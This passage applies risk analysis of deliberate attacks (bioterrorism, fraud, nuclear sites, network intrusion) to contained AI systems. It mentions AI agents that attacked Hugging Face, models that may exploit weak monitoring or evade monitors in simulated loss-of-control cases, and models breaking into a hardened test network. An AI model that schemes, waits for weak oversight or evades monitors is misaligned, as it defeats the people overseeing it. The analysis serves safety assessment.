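Steady rates of fraud, like the steady breaches that Littlewood and colleagues describe, depend on many separate attackers. UK Finance counted about 3.3 million cases in 2024. If the cases were independent, chance alone would move that number by about 1,800 in a typical year, or 0.05%. One gang may stop and another may find a new method, but neither changes the total much. When the only attacker is one dishonest employee, there are no others to average out changes in that person's behaviour.

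A contained AI system may run as thousands of copies, but they count as far fewer independent systems because copies of one model tend to fail together. They can also share a discovery much faster than fraudsters can, as the agents at Hugging Face did once one of them had confirmed a way in.

The events must also be frequent enough for the defender to count and small enough to survive. This condition holds quite well for minor misbehaviour. People give AI agents enormous numbers of tasks, and a company can measure how often its agents ignore a warning in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. These counts avoid part of the problem with tests, because future real use is much more likely to be exchangeable with past real use than with tests.

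Nobody can use this method to count escapes that would cause a catastrophe, and the frequency of small violations may be a poor guide to them. A careless model that often ignores warnings might never attempt anything worse, while a model waiting for one good opportunity would have every reason to respect the warnings. Monitoring real use helps only if the model cannot tell when the monitoring is weak, and Anthropic is not confident of that. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company thinks its models may understand its oversight better than researchers believe.

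Rates also need to change slowly compared with the time it takes to measure them. Fraud rates seem to meet this condition because banks and criminals adapt at similar speeds. Navaie argues that alignment researchers cannot adopt a numerical target like aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, partly because the dynamics are not stationary.

A recent test shows how fast AI systems can change. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and that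 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Applying the rule of three to Sol's failures would have given an upper bound on Sol's success rate but no information about its successor's, however many runs Sol had failed.

The result is a limited measure of danger because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But all three models faced the same network, so the result is still hard to dismiss as evidence of change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

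If rates change with every new model, analysts may be able to predict each model's rate from its other characteristics. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 13 models in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They used 29 separate evaluation tasks to score each model for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They also ran the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure when a model both completed a harmful objective and got past a monitor. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate.

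That correlation is impressive for a score built from tests that take few resources to run, and it suggests that the differences between models are not just noise. But with only 13 models, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the 13 belong to the same Qwen family. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Huang and colleagues also predicted test results from other test results, so a model that recognised both kinds as tests could look equally safe in each.

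Comparisons with real use suggest that tests are better at ranking models than at estimating rates. OpenAI found that models which scored better on its test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in production, though all of them did worse in the test than in production. A company could reasonably use such a test to choose between two models, but to estimate how often the chosen one will ignore a warning, it would have to count cases in real use. It would have to start counting again when it replaced the model or changed the barriers around it.

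## Whether a deliberate act can be given a probability

Analysts can estimate the probability of an act as common as ignoring a warning by counting cases in real use. Deliberate releases of pathogens are so rare that there are almost no cases to count, so analysts usually have to ask experts for a probability. The US Department of Homeland Security did this on a large scale in 2006, and risk analysts argued for the next several years about whether such estimates are useful.

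### The 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

A 2004 presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years, to guide spending on biodefence. The research contractor Battelle carried out the first assessment, which covered 27 natural pathogens and one engineered agent, an anthrax strain resistant to several drugs. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes an event tree that began with a terrorist group's decision to attack and continued through its choice of target, its choice of pathogen and its attempt to obtain it. Dozens of experts on biological weapons supplied the probabilities, and computer models were used to estimate casualties. The department then ranked the 28 agents by risk.

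In outline, this is the formula that the department used for terrorism in general:

risk = probability of attack × probability of success given attack × consequence of a successful attack.

Analysts calculate the risk of an attack by multiplying three factors, which they call threat, vulnerability and consequence. If an attack has a 2% chance of happening this year, would succeed half the time and would kill 10,000 people if it did, the risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation for laboratory accidents has the same form, but the first factor for an attack is the probability of an attempt, which depends on somebody's decision.

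At the department's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment. Its final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department corrected it. The committee criticised mathematical errors and disease models that needed data nobody had, but its main objection was to the experts' probabilities for what terrorists would choose. It held that such a probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists watch the defences and keep adjusting their plans to exploit weaknesses, while the experts' figures rested on past events. The committee added that a first attack would change every assumption in the model, so the department could not treat later attacks as repeats of the first.

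Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the department's method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to it using aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities together and then by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

Any one detailed plan is improbable in advance, but an event tree adds up the risks of all the plans in it, so a low probability for each plan is not in itself an error. The method goes badly wrong only if analysts multiply probabilities for linked choices as if the choices were independent. Suppose a group picks one of 20 targets, one of 20 weapons and one of 20 delivery methods, with each option equally likely. If the choices are independent, each combination has a 1 in 8,000 chance. If the target determines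 the other two, the combination that suits a given target has a 1 in 20 chance. An event tree can represent this dependence only if the experts give each probability conditional on the earlier choices.

### The department's reply

Officials saw a draft in January 2008 and responded in the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). They denied that the assessment had ignored the terrorists' intelligence. Analysts from the intelligence agencies had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, and they had real but incomplete information about what terrorist groups do. According to the officials, one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting that an analyst could account for all this in a single number.

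The officials also objected to the committee's alternative, which was to assume that terrorists choose whatever does the most damage. They pointed out that the US government, after years of modeling, still could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A terrorist would act on the consequences he expected, and nobody had data on those expectations.

They admitted one real mistake in the mathematics, in the expected number of repeated attacks, and said it could not have affected the results. The department had reported each agent's risk as a share of the total. If one agent causes 30 expected deaths a year and another causes 10, their shares are 75% and 25%, and the shares stay the same if attacks with both agents become a hundred times as frequent. Ranking agents this way requires only the relative probabilities of different attacks, which may be easier to judge than the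 chance of any attack at all. But a government cannot use such a ranking to decide how much to spend on biodefence in total, and the committee wanted the department to publish the actual magnitudes.

The officials also complained that the committee had changed its mind. Its interim report in 2007 had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had not yet seen the full assessment then, while the officials said they had sent it to the chairman, Gregory Parnell, and another key member months earlier.

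An analyst may well have allowed for a terrorist's intelligence, as the department said, but readers can't tell how from a single number. They also can't tell how the probability would change if the government bought a vaccine or guarded a different city.

### Probability as a state of knowledge

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt, Sokolowski and Collins defended the use of probabilities. They were not neutral, since Steve Bennett had managed the assessment for the department, and Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had polled experts for the department's reply. They expected that no single method, including event trees, would be enough by itself.

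Their main argument rests on the assumption that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows now. In this respect they see "no fundamental difference" between a terrorist attack and the failure of a machine. An engineer may give a pump a 1% chance of breaking tomorrow, even though the crack that will break it is either there already or not. The 1% describes the engineer's knowledge, and it will change if she inspects the pump. Similarly, a terrorist may already know that he will attack next week, but an analyst who doesn't know this is not wrong to put the chance at 10%.

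On this view, analysts can assign probabilities to what terrorists choose to do, because a probability need not come from a random process. They can do so even when they know little, because one purpose of a probability is to express ignorance.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with examples in which estimates of this kind mislead a defender. They were not neutral either, since the National Research Council lists both as members of Parnell's committee.

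### Estimates that the attacker reads

In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker reads the ranking and picks the third, avoiding the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard. The attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. In another example, the attacker does not know which attack would work, so he tries whichever one the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, even a randomly generated one.

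Both examples require the attacker to see the estimate, and the department had classified the 2006 assessment as secret. But an attacker can infer part of a secret ranking from how the defender spends money. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Brown, Carlyle and Wood, 2008) argues that a government cannot hide national-scale investments from its taxpayers, and so cannot hide them from terrorists.

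Even a published estimate can be right if the analyst allows for the response to it. Suppose the chance of an attack on a port is 0.8 − 0.6f, where f is the probability that the government announces. If it announces 80%, the attacker expects heavy guards and the true chance falls to 32%. If it announces 20%, the true chance rises to 68%. If it announces 50%, the true chance is 50%. The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954, for election forecasts, that there is always at least one forecast that will be correct when published, as long as people's response has no sudden jumps as the forecast changes. The response of Brown and Cox's first attacker does have a sudden jump, because swapping the third and fourth places in the ranking makes him abandon one plan completely and adopt another.

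The analyst would still have to know how the attacker responds, which requires a lot of information that isn't needed for a pump.

### An attacker who waits

In the third example, the attacker watches conditions from day to day and attacks only when his chance of success reaches some minimum, which is higher the more patient he is. The example does not depend on his seeing the estimate. Brown and Cox give no figures for this example. As an illustration, suppose the chance of success on any day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, independently of other days.

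| Lowest chance of success that the attacker accepts | Average day of the attack | Average chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Day 1 | 50% |
| 90% | Day 10 | 95% |
| 99% | Day 100 | 99.5% |

The defences are the same in every row, so "probability of success given attack" has no single value until someone specifies how patient the attacker is.

An analyst who does not know how patient an attacker is can average over the possibilities, but she has to average the chance of a successful attack, rather than averaging the chances of attack and of success separately. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be the kind who attacks at once or the kind who waits for a 90% chance of success. The chance of an attack on the first day is then 55%, the average of 100% for the first kind and 10% for the second. If the analyst multiplies this by 72.5%, the average of the two success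 rates, she gets a 40% chance of a successful attack on the first day. The true figure is 30%, because an attack that day probably comes from the impatient kind and so has only a 54% chance of success.

The formula gives the right answer if the vulnerability estimate is conditional on an attack in the period that the threat estimate covers. Experts can easily miss this condition if one group estimates the threat and another estimates the vulnerability without considering how long the attacker might wait.

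### An attacker who does research

Brown and Cox's most detailed example concerns an attacker who can carry out only one of two plans, such as attacks on two port cities. Both sides know at the start that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an unprotected city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the money and cut them to 200,000 in either city. The defences reduce deaths without making the attack less likely to succeed. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he picks the plan with the better chance.

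Suppose the attacker can find out for certain whether B would work before he chooses a target. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he attacks B and succeeds. In the other 40% of cases he tries A, which works 30% of the time. In a simple analysis that left out this investigation, he would be certain to choose B, and the defender should put everything into protecting it.

Protecting only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the money saves an average of 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 lives from attacks on B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 from attacks on A, for a total of 576,000. So the defender should split the money, even though B is still the more likely target.

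Whether a deliberate act can be given a probability depends on what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox give the attack probabilities for three cases, and the expected deaths can be calculated from those probabilities.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance that he attacks A | Chance that he attacks B | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the money |
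|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work, choosing A if both would | 30% | 42% | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last case, there is a 28% chance that neither plan would work and the attacker stays at home. Brown and Cox conclude that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, and that better information for attackers may reduce the threat. Their own numbers don't support this, because the attacker gives up only on attacks that would have failed. A successful attack is therefore as likely as in the second case and more likely than in the first. If the defender chooses the best defence in each case, expected deaths are lowest when the attacker can find out nothing decisive.

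Partial information may not affect the attacker's choice. If he could learn from research only whether B's chance of success is 80% or 40%, and whether A's is 35% or 25%, he would choose B whatever he learned. The defender therefore needs to know only whether the attacker could discover something that would change his choice.

The attacker in this example never sees the defender's analysis. Unlike the ranking examples, it would work just as well against a secret assessment.

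### Strong and weak attackers

In the last example, the attackers know that some of them are much better trained than others, while the defender relies on records of past attacks. Type A attacks succeeded 505 times in 1,100 (46%) and type B attacks 110 times in 1,011 (11%), which makes type A seem the obvious one to defend against.

| | Type A attacks | Type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
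| Weak attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because the strong attackers nearly always used it. If the defender made type A impossible and everyone switched to type B, with each group keeping its current type B success rate, overall success would rise from 29% to 49%, although a prediction from the pooled record would be a fall to 11%.

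Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can occur without an intelligent opponent. A hospital that treats the sickest patients can have a higher overall death rate than another hospital, even if its death rates are lower for both mild and severe cases. Unlike a storm, a strategic attacker can also respond to defences by switching targets.

The example also doesn't explain why the strong attackers chose type A 99% of the time if they knew that type B worked nearly twice as well. Perhaps type B costs far more or does less damage. The reason would affect how many of them switched, so dividing the table by type of attacker would still not be enough to predict what happens after the defences change.

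### What the examples refute

None of these examples shows that a deliberate act cannot have a probability. Brown and Cox use probabilities in all of their calculations. The 40% chance of an attack on A is the defender's own estimate, conditional on what the defender knows, including that the attacker will investigate B. Brown and Cox accept that the case for giving every event a subjective probability seems "impeccable" for a single decision-maker, and they say that modelling what an attacker will learn is possible. They object to probabilities that leave out what the attacker will learn.

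An analyst who does not know whether the attacker can investigate B can put a probability on that too. In the first two cases of the example, protecting only B is better if the chance that he can investigate is below 62.5%, and splitting the money is better above that. When the attacker's information is unknown, Brown and Cox prefer to choose the defence whose worst case is least bad, but the defender in the example does not have to do so.

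So Ezell and colleagues are right about what a probability is, but their claim that there is no fundamental difference is harder to accept when the probability has a practical use. If a defender protects one port, the attacker may switch to another, whereas cracks do not move to another valve when an engineer strengthens one. The defender therefore needs an attack probability for each port under every combination of defences she might choose. Experts could supply these in principle, but ten defences, each of which the government can buy or not, make 1,024 combinations. Beyond a handful of options, it is more practical to describe how the attacker chooses and calculate the probabilities from that.

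Whether the experts' numbers are accurate is a separate question. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) as evidence that experts predict political and military events slightly worse than random guessing would. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some forecasters did much better than chance, mostly on questions that had an answer within about a year. Those forecasters could compare their past predictions with what had happened, but experts on bioterrorism can almost never do this because there have been so few attacks.

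### Calculating the attacker's choice

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposed three ways to make the attacker's choice an output of the risk model. The committee wanted the department to explore them in addition to event trees, and did not claim that any of them would be enough alone. One keeps the tree but replaces each probability for a terrorist's decision with a rule that he takes the most damaging branch. Another treats smallpox as a two-player game, with random variables for the costs because nobody knows the cost of each combination of attack and defence.

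The third was a defender–attacker–defender model. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses an attack, and the defender responds with whatever the investment has made available. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, built such a model for bioterrorism, in which the attacker is also unsure whether he can obtain the pathogen he wants. Brown and colleagues give an example with invented numbers that is small enough to work through by hand. The table shows the expected damage from three possible attacks, before any response.

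| Defence bought | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Programme 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Programme 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Programme 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Programmes 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose the defender has a budget of 3, enough for programme 1 or programme 2, and asks experts how likely each attack is. They say 80% for attack 2 and 10% for each of the others. With those probabilities, the expected damage is 5.7 under programme 1 and 7.7 under programme 2, so she buys programme 1. The attacker sees this, chooses attack 1 and does 10 units of damage. If she had asked how he would respond to each programme, she would have chosen programme 2, which limits the damage to 8.

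The last stage reduces the damage further. Programme 2 allows two responses, such as distributing different medicines. The first reduces the damage from attacks 2 and 3 by 1 each, and the second reduces only the damage from attack 2, by 2. In this model, the defender must divide her effort between the responses without knowing which attack has happened. If she divides it equally, attack 2 does 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 units of damage and attack 3 does 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. Attack 1 does 6, so the attacker has no reason to use it.

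The attacker can guarantee himself an expected damage of 6.5 by choosing between attacks 2 and 3 with equal probability. If he always used attack 2, the defender could put all her effort into the second response and hold the damage to 6. The reasoning is the same as for the penalty takers. So the model gives each attack a probability, 50% for attacks 2 and 3 and zero for attack 1, without anyone asking an expert.

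The calculation also gives the value of better detection and of a larger budget. If the defender could identify the attack before responding, the damage under programme 2 would fall from 6.5 to 6. With a budget of 5, she could buy programmes 1 and 2 together and cut the damage to 3.5.

All this assumes that the attacker knows the table and wants to do as much damage as possible. The committee thought this reasonable for al-Qaeda and cited a captured training manual. It added that if a terrorist wants something else, the defender will do better than the model predicts. The same is true if the terrorist misjudges the consequences, so the officials' objection doesn't make 6.5 too low. But it does mean the 50% is a poor forecast of what a real attacker would do, and the defender may spend money guarding against an attack nobody would try.

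### Attackers with uncertain goals

David Banks, a statistician who had also been on the committee, proposed a way round this with David Ríos Insua and Jesús Rios in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). Game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and options, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a combination of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume common knowledge.

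The defender describes the attacker's decision from his point of view, including what he wants, what he believes about his chances and what he can do. She is unsure about all of these, so she gives each a probability distribution. She then draws a hypothetical attacker from the distributions, works out what he would do against a particular defence, and repeats this many times. She uses the share of hypothetical attackers who choose an attack as the probability of that attack under that defence. She then picks the defence with the lowest expected loss.

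In the two-port example, suppose the defender thinks there are three possible kinds of attacker. The first two, from Brown and Cox, want only to succeed. The third wants to kill as many people as possible and can see the defences.

| Kind of attacker | Probability | Expected deaths if she protects only B | Expected deaths if she splits the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to succeed, cannot investigate | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
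| Wants to succeed, can investigate B | 20% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Wants to kill, sees the defences | 20% | 300,000 | 120,000 |
| Average | | 132,000 | 124,800 |

The third kind attacks A if B is protected, because a 30% chance of killing a million people is worse than a 60% chance of killing 100,000. Splitting the money is therefore better on average, even though protecting B would be better against the most likely kind of attacker. The chance of an attack on A is 28% if she protects only B and 8% if she splits the money. The experts' single figures could not show how this chance depends on her choice of defence.

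The method shifts the guesswork to the probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, which are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If the killer had a probability of only 10% and the first kind 70%, protecting B would be better, with 108,000 expected deaths against 124,800. The attacker may also be anticipating the defender's choice, and the defender may be allowing for that. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, so in practice the analyst has to stop after a step or two.

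Still, evidence about what someone wants or can do is usually easier to find than evidence about whether they will attack this year. If new information shows that a group has no laboratory, the analyst knows to change the estimate of its capability.

### Goals, information and capabilities of an AI system

For an AI system, capabilities are the easiest of the three to measure, because a developer can give the system tasks and see which it completes. But these measurements go out of date quickly, as the AI Security Institute found when a new model broke into its Zero Energy network. A defender–attacker–defender model also requires a list of possible attacks, and a capable system may find one that is not on the list.

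A developer can record what an agent reads during a task, which an intelligence agency cannot do with a terrorist. Establishing what the agent believes is harder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mistaken about the scorer, so an analyst who worked out their best choice from the true rules would have predicted that they had no reason to attack. This is the problem of perceived consequences that the department's officials raised in 2008. The worst-case model would still have covered the attack if someone had listed it.

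Analysts know least about goals. METR found the agents' motives hard to separate even with their written reasoning. A model may not always have a stable goal. If Hägele and colleagues are right that models' errors become more scattered as their reasoning gets longer, an analyst who assumes that a model picks the best option for some fixed purpose will sometimes be wrong. Giving each of several possible goals a probability, as in adversarial risk analysis, would be more honest than choosing one, but at present those probabilities would come mostly from judgement.

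Unlike terrorism analysts, developers can put thousands of copies of the same model in the same situation, change one barrier and count how often the copies choose differently. The AI Security Institute ran a small experiment of this kind when it made the limits of a task explicit in its instructions to GPT-6 Astra. With enough such experiments, a developer could measure how the probability of an attempt depends on defences instead of deriving it from assumed goals. The results would apply only to that model, and only if its copies did not treat the experiment as a test.

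## Figures that do not need the probability of an attempt

When analysts cannot get the probability of an attempt from experiments, they can still calculate the chance that an attempt would succeed, or how rare attempts would have to be for the risk to be acceptable.

### Bounds without independence

Suppose three barriers fail with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001. If they aren't independent, the probability may be higher, but it can't exceed 0.01, because all three can't fail more often than the best one does.

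The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that limits of this kind are the tightest possible for someone who knows nothing about the dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, explain how to use these Fréchet bounds in risk assessment. For n events with probabilities a₁ to aₙ,

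max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n occur) ≤ min(a₁, …, aₙ).

The lower limit is above zero only when failures are common. Two barriers that each fail 60% of the time must fail together at least 20% of the time, because their failure rates add up to 120%. For the three barriers in the example, the lower limit is zero.

The upper limit shows how much a low estimate depends on the assumption of independence. In his last three steps, Fouchier divided a rate of 1.4 infections in 10,000 laboratory-years by 10, 2.9 and 5, which gave about one in a million. Without that assumption, only the largest reduction is certain, so the rate could be as high as 1.4 in 100,000, even if his factor of 10 is right.

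When laboratories operate in parallel, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one fails. This chance lies between the largest single probability and the sum of all of them. With 100 laboratories that each have a 0.2% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape is between 0.2% and 20%. If escapes are independent, it is 18%, close to the upper limit. Klotz and Sylvester could therefore have understated the chance of an escape only slightly by ignoring dependence when they compounded the probabilities.

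Measuring the correlation between two barriers can give false comfort. Correlations can run from −1 to 1, but Ferson and colleagues point out that many pairs of events can't reach the ends of that range. For barriers that fail with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.2, the highest possible correlation is about 0.2. At that value the second barrier fails every time the first does, but an analyst could easily take it for a weak connection.

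Knowing only that the dependence is positive doesn't help much either. It raises the lower limit on the probability that two barriers both fail to the product of their failure probabilities, but leaves the upper limit unchanged. Evidence that two particular barriers are independent is more useful. If engineers can show this for the barriers with failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the upper limit on the probability that all three fail falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, regardless of the third barrier.

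The bounds allow for any dependence between barriers, but each barrier's failure probability must hold for attempts that the hazard has chosen. If the 0.01 comes from random demands, a hazard that has found a design fault in that barrier may get past it every time. The limit is then 0.05, set by the best remaining barrier.

The limit of 0.01 also applies to a single attempt at all three barriers. A hazard that can make 100 independent tries at each barrier, and keep its progress between tries, has a 63% chance of getting past the best one. The limit for the whole campaign is then 63%, and the two weaker barriers do not lower it.

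### Assuming that the attack happens

Attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to count, so the people who design their defences usually begin by assuming that one will happen. They then estimate the chance that guards interrupt the attackers before they finish, and the chance that guards who arrive in time stop them, which the engineers call neutralisation. This gives a conditional risk:

P(success given attack) = 1 − P(interruption) × P(neutralisation given interruption).

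If guards have a 0.9 chance of interrupting an attack and a 0.8 chance of neutralising one they have interrupted, the defence stops 72% of attacks and 28% succeed. Multiplying the two chances doesn't assume independence, because the 0.8 applies only to interrupted attacks.

The chance of interruption depends on detecting attackers early enough for guards to reach them before they finish. Suppose attackers need two minutes to get from the fence to a steel door, four minutes to cut through it and three more to reach and damage their target. The guards need five minutes to respond to an alarm. A sensor on the fence gives the guards nine minutes, and one on the outside of the door gives them seven. A sensor just inside the door gives them only three, so it adds nothing to the chance of interruption, however reliable it is. If the fence sensor detects 70% of attackers and the sensor on the outside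 of the door detects two-thirds of those who got past the fence unnoticed, the chance of interruption is 90%.

All these times and probabilities depend on who is attacking. A team with better tools might cut through the door in one minute, and a larger team might defeat the guards. Regulators therefore specify a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general version, which includes well-trained attackers with inside help, but keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. It also tests the defences of nuclear power plants with mock attacks.

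A figure of 28% applies only to the specified attackers. If a larger group reduced the chance of neutralisation to 0.3, the group's chance of success would be 73%. The description may also omit some threats. In 2007, for example, the Commission excluded deliberate airliner crashes because it considered other parts of the government responsible for preventing them.

The description also needs to include how long the attackers can wait, because Brown and Cox's point about patient attackers applies to guards and fences too. Suppose that illness leaves the guards short-handed one night in 50, and their chance of stopping the attackers then falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The attackers' average chance of success over all nights is still below 29%, but attackers who can recognise a short-handed night and wait for it will succeed 55% of the time.

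A government can't work out how much to spend from a conditional risk alone, even a correct one, since 28% per attack could mean one disaster in a decade or none in 10,000 years, depending on how often attacks happen. The figure is more useful for comparing ways of defending one site against one group. For example, new sensors that raise the chance of interruption from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut the attackers' chance of success from 28% to 21%, while guard training that raises the chance of neutralisation from 0.8 to 0.9 would cut it to 19%.

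### How rare attempts must be

An analyst who knows the chance of success can also work backwards from the risk that people are willing to accept:

highest acceptable attempt rate = acceptable risk per year / chance of success per attempt.

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. The probability of an attempt must then stay below 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year, which is one attempt in 500 years. Experts who disagree about whether the probability is 0.001% or 0.1% a year can still agree that it is low enough.

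Break-even rates can also show whether leaving out deliberate acts matters. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that accidents give one laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic in a year. If a stolen virus had a 50% chance of causing one, theft would add as much risk as accidents at a rate of 0.02% to 0.2% per laboratory-year. If ten people have access to the virus, this is one theft in every 5,000 to 50,000 person-years. Unless theft is much rarer than that, the accident figure leaves out a substantial part of the risk.

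A similar calculation can show whether a defence is worth its price. Suppose that guards cost $10 million a year and cut an attacker's chance of success from 50% to 10%, and that a successful attack would do $5 billion of damage. The guards save an average of $2 billion per attack, so they pay for themselves if there would be at least one attack every 200 years, on average, without them. If they also discourage attacks, they are worth more.

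When a hazard has many opportunities, the break-even rate for each one is extremely small. If people give an AI system a million tasks a day, a limit of 0.2% a year allows one attempt in about 180 billion tasks. By the rule of three, showing that attempts were this rare would take about 550 billion trials without an attempt, even if the model never recognised a trial. A developer can't realistically run that many, so it would have to reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, or show that most tasks give the model no opportunity.

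The division also gives the wrong limit if the chance of success changes with the attempt rate. An attacker who waits until he is 95% likely to succeed may make very few attempts, but the acceptable rate of attempts for him is about 0.01% a year, not 0.2%. Deciding whether the true rate is below the limit still takes judgement, because a site would need about 1,500 years without an attempt to show from the record alone that attempts happen in fewer than 0.2% of years.

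### Effort in place of time

A computer that nobody attacks can run for decades without a breach, however weak its defences. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker makes before a breach. Effort can include money, skill and time, even time spent practising on a different system. It doesn't have to take long, since a bribe takes only a moment to offer and its chance of success depends on its size.

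The problem has two parts: how breaches depend on effort, and how much effort attackers will spend in a given year. The second part includes the probability of an attempt, so Littlewood and colleagues set it aside and looked for figures such as the average effort needed for a breach.

To find out whether anyone could measure this, two of them joined researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg for an experiment. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot, in which the researchers asked students to break into a working network of 22 Unix workstations. They wanted 10 to 15 attackers with similar skills, so they chose final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. The students had ordinary user accounts and could touch the workstations, but not the central file server.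 The researchers did not plant any weaknesses. The network's regular administrator monitored it as lightly as usual, and an experimenter enforced the rules because other people were using the network.

Jonsson and Olovsson later studied a fuller experiment with undergraduates. In *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), they suggest that attackers go through three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed, and then mostly by luck. In the standard attack phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have to invent new methods, and their chance of success falls again.

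Their 1997 article, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, reports that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution. If the average time is m hours, the chance of getting through h hours of attack without a breach is then

P(no breach) = e^(−h/m).

If the time needed to breach a system is exponentially distributed with an average of five hours, the system has an 82% chance of resisting an hour of attack and a 14% chance of resisting ten hours. An attacker who has failed for three hours is then no closer to a breach than one who has just started, unlike an attacker working through a list of passwords.

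The breaches in the standard phase also looked statistically alike. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply, which is surprising because every breach was deliberate. But the result does not measure how often attacks begin, and it covers only one of the three phases. Once an owner repairs all the known weaknesses, attackers can do little except invent new methods, so an average from the standard phase is least useful for the best-defended systems.

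The students' skill also limits what the figures can show, since an experienced criminal might need much less time. More recent researchers have recruited stronger attackers. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) recorded 19 or 20 skilled attackers in each of three experiments, working for two eight-hour days in a simulated company network. They were studying biases in the attackers' thinking, but their set-up also shows how much effort such an experiment can cover, since twenty people working for 16 hours provide 320 hours of attack. If none of them got in, and the effort needed for a breach followed an exponential distribution, the rule of three would show only that the average effort needed was more than about 107 hours, which a determined group could spend in a week.

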